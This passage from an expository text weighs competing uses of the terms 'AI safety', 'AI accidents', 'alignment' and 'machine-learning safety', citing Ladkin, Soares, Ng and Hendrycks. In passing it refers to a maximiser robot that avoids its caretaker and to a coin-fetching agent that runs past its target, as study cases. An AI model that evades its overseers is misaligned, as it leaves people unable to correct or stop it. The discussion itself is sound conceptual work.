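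Safety engineers have an older complaint about how AI researchers use the word "safety". In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) looked at a list of "AI safety" topics that included poisoned data, models that people cannot interpret, and systems that must remain under human control. He found no connection to harm or damage, which safety normally means avoiding, and suspected that the researchers were talking about reliability. A robot that never leaves its charging bay is safe but unreliable, and a robot can also reliably do something unsafe, such as hitting a pedestrian on every trip. The distinction is useful because the coin experiment by itself shows only unreliable behaviour. Calling it a safety problem requires saying what such a system would control and whom it could hurt.

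An essay from around 2017 proposed replacing many uses of "AI risk" with "AI accidents", because its author thought "risk" made newcomers imagine malicious machines. "Accident" would put a racist sentencing program, a stock-market crash caused by automated trading and a misdirected superintelligence on one scale, so people who disagreed about the most extreme cases could still cooperate on the others. One reader replied that most robotics already consists of stopping robots from bumping into things, so the new name could attract money to the wrong research. Another objected that an accident sounds like a departure from a system's normal behaviour, while the worry is about systems whose normal behaviour is destructive. The robot that avoids the caretaker supports the second objection, since it is working exactly as a maximiser should.

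Soares dislikes the term "safety" because it covers only part of what he wants. A machine that does nothing useful can be safe, and he worries that researchers will build one and think they have solved the problem. Following Yudkowsky, he calls an artificial general intelligence safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects anyone who could meet even this low standard with a powerful system could soon make the risk much smaller. He prefers "alignment", though he admits its meaning is shifting too. A commenter pointed out that people now use it for getting weak systems to follow instructions.

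Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, would drop "AI safety" for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He accepts that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot, because of how people built it. Learned agents seem closer to the aeroplane. The coin-fetching network would run past the coin even if a well-meaning person used it for its intended purpose.

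The term "machine-learning safety" avoids some of these arguments because it names a method. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for research that emphasizes long-term risks and rare but extreme events, so it covers more than small or immediate harms. But it would exclude the hand-written planner that avoids the caretaker, even though the same arithmetic applies to a trained agent that does so.
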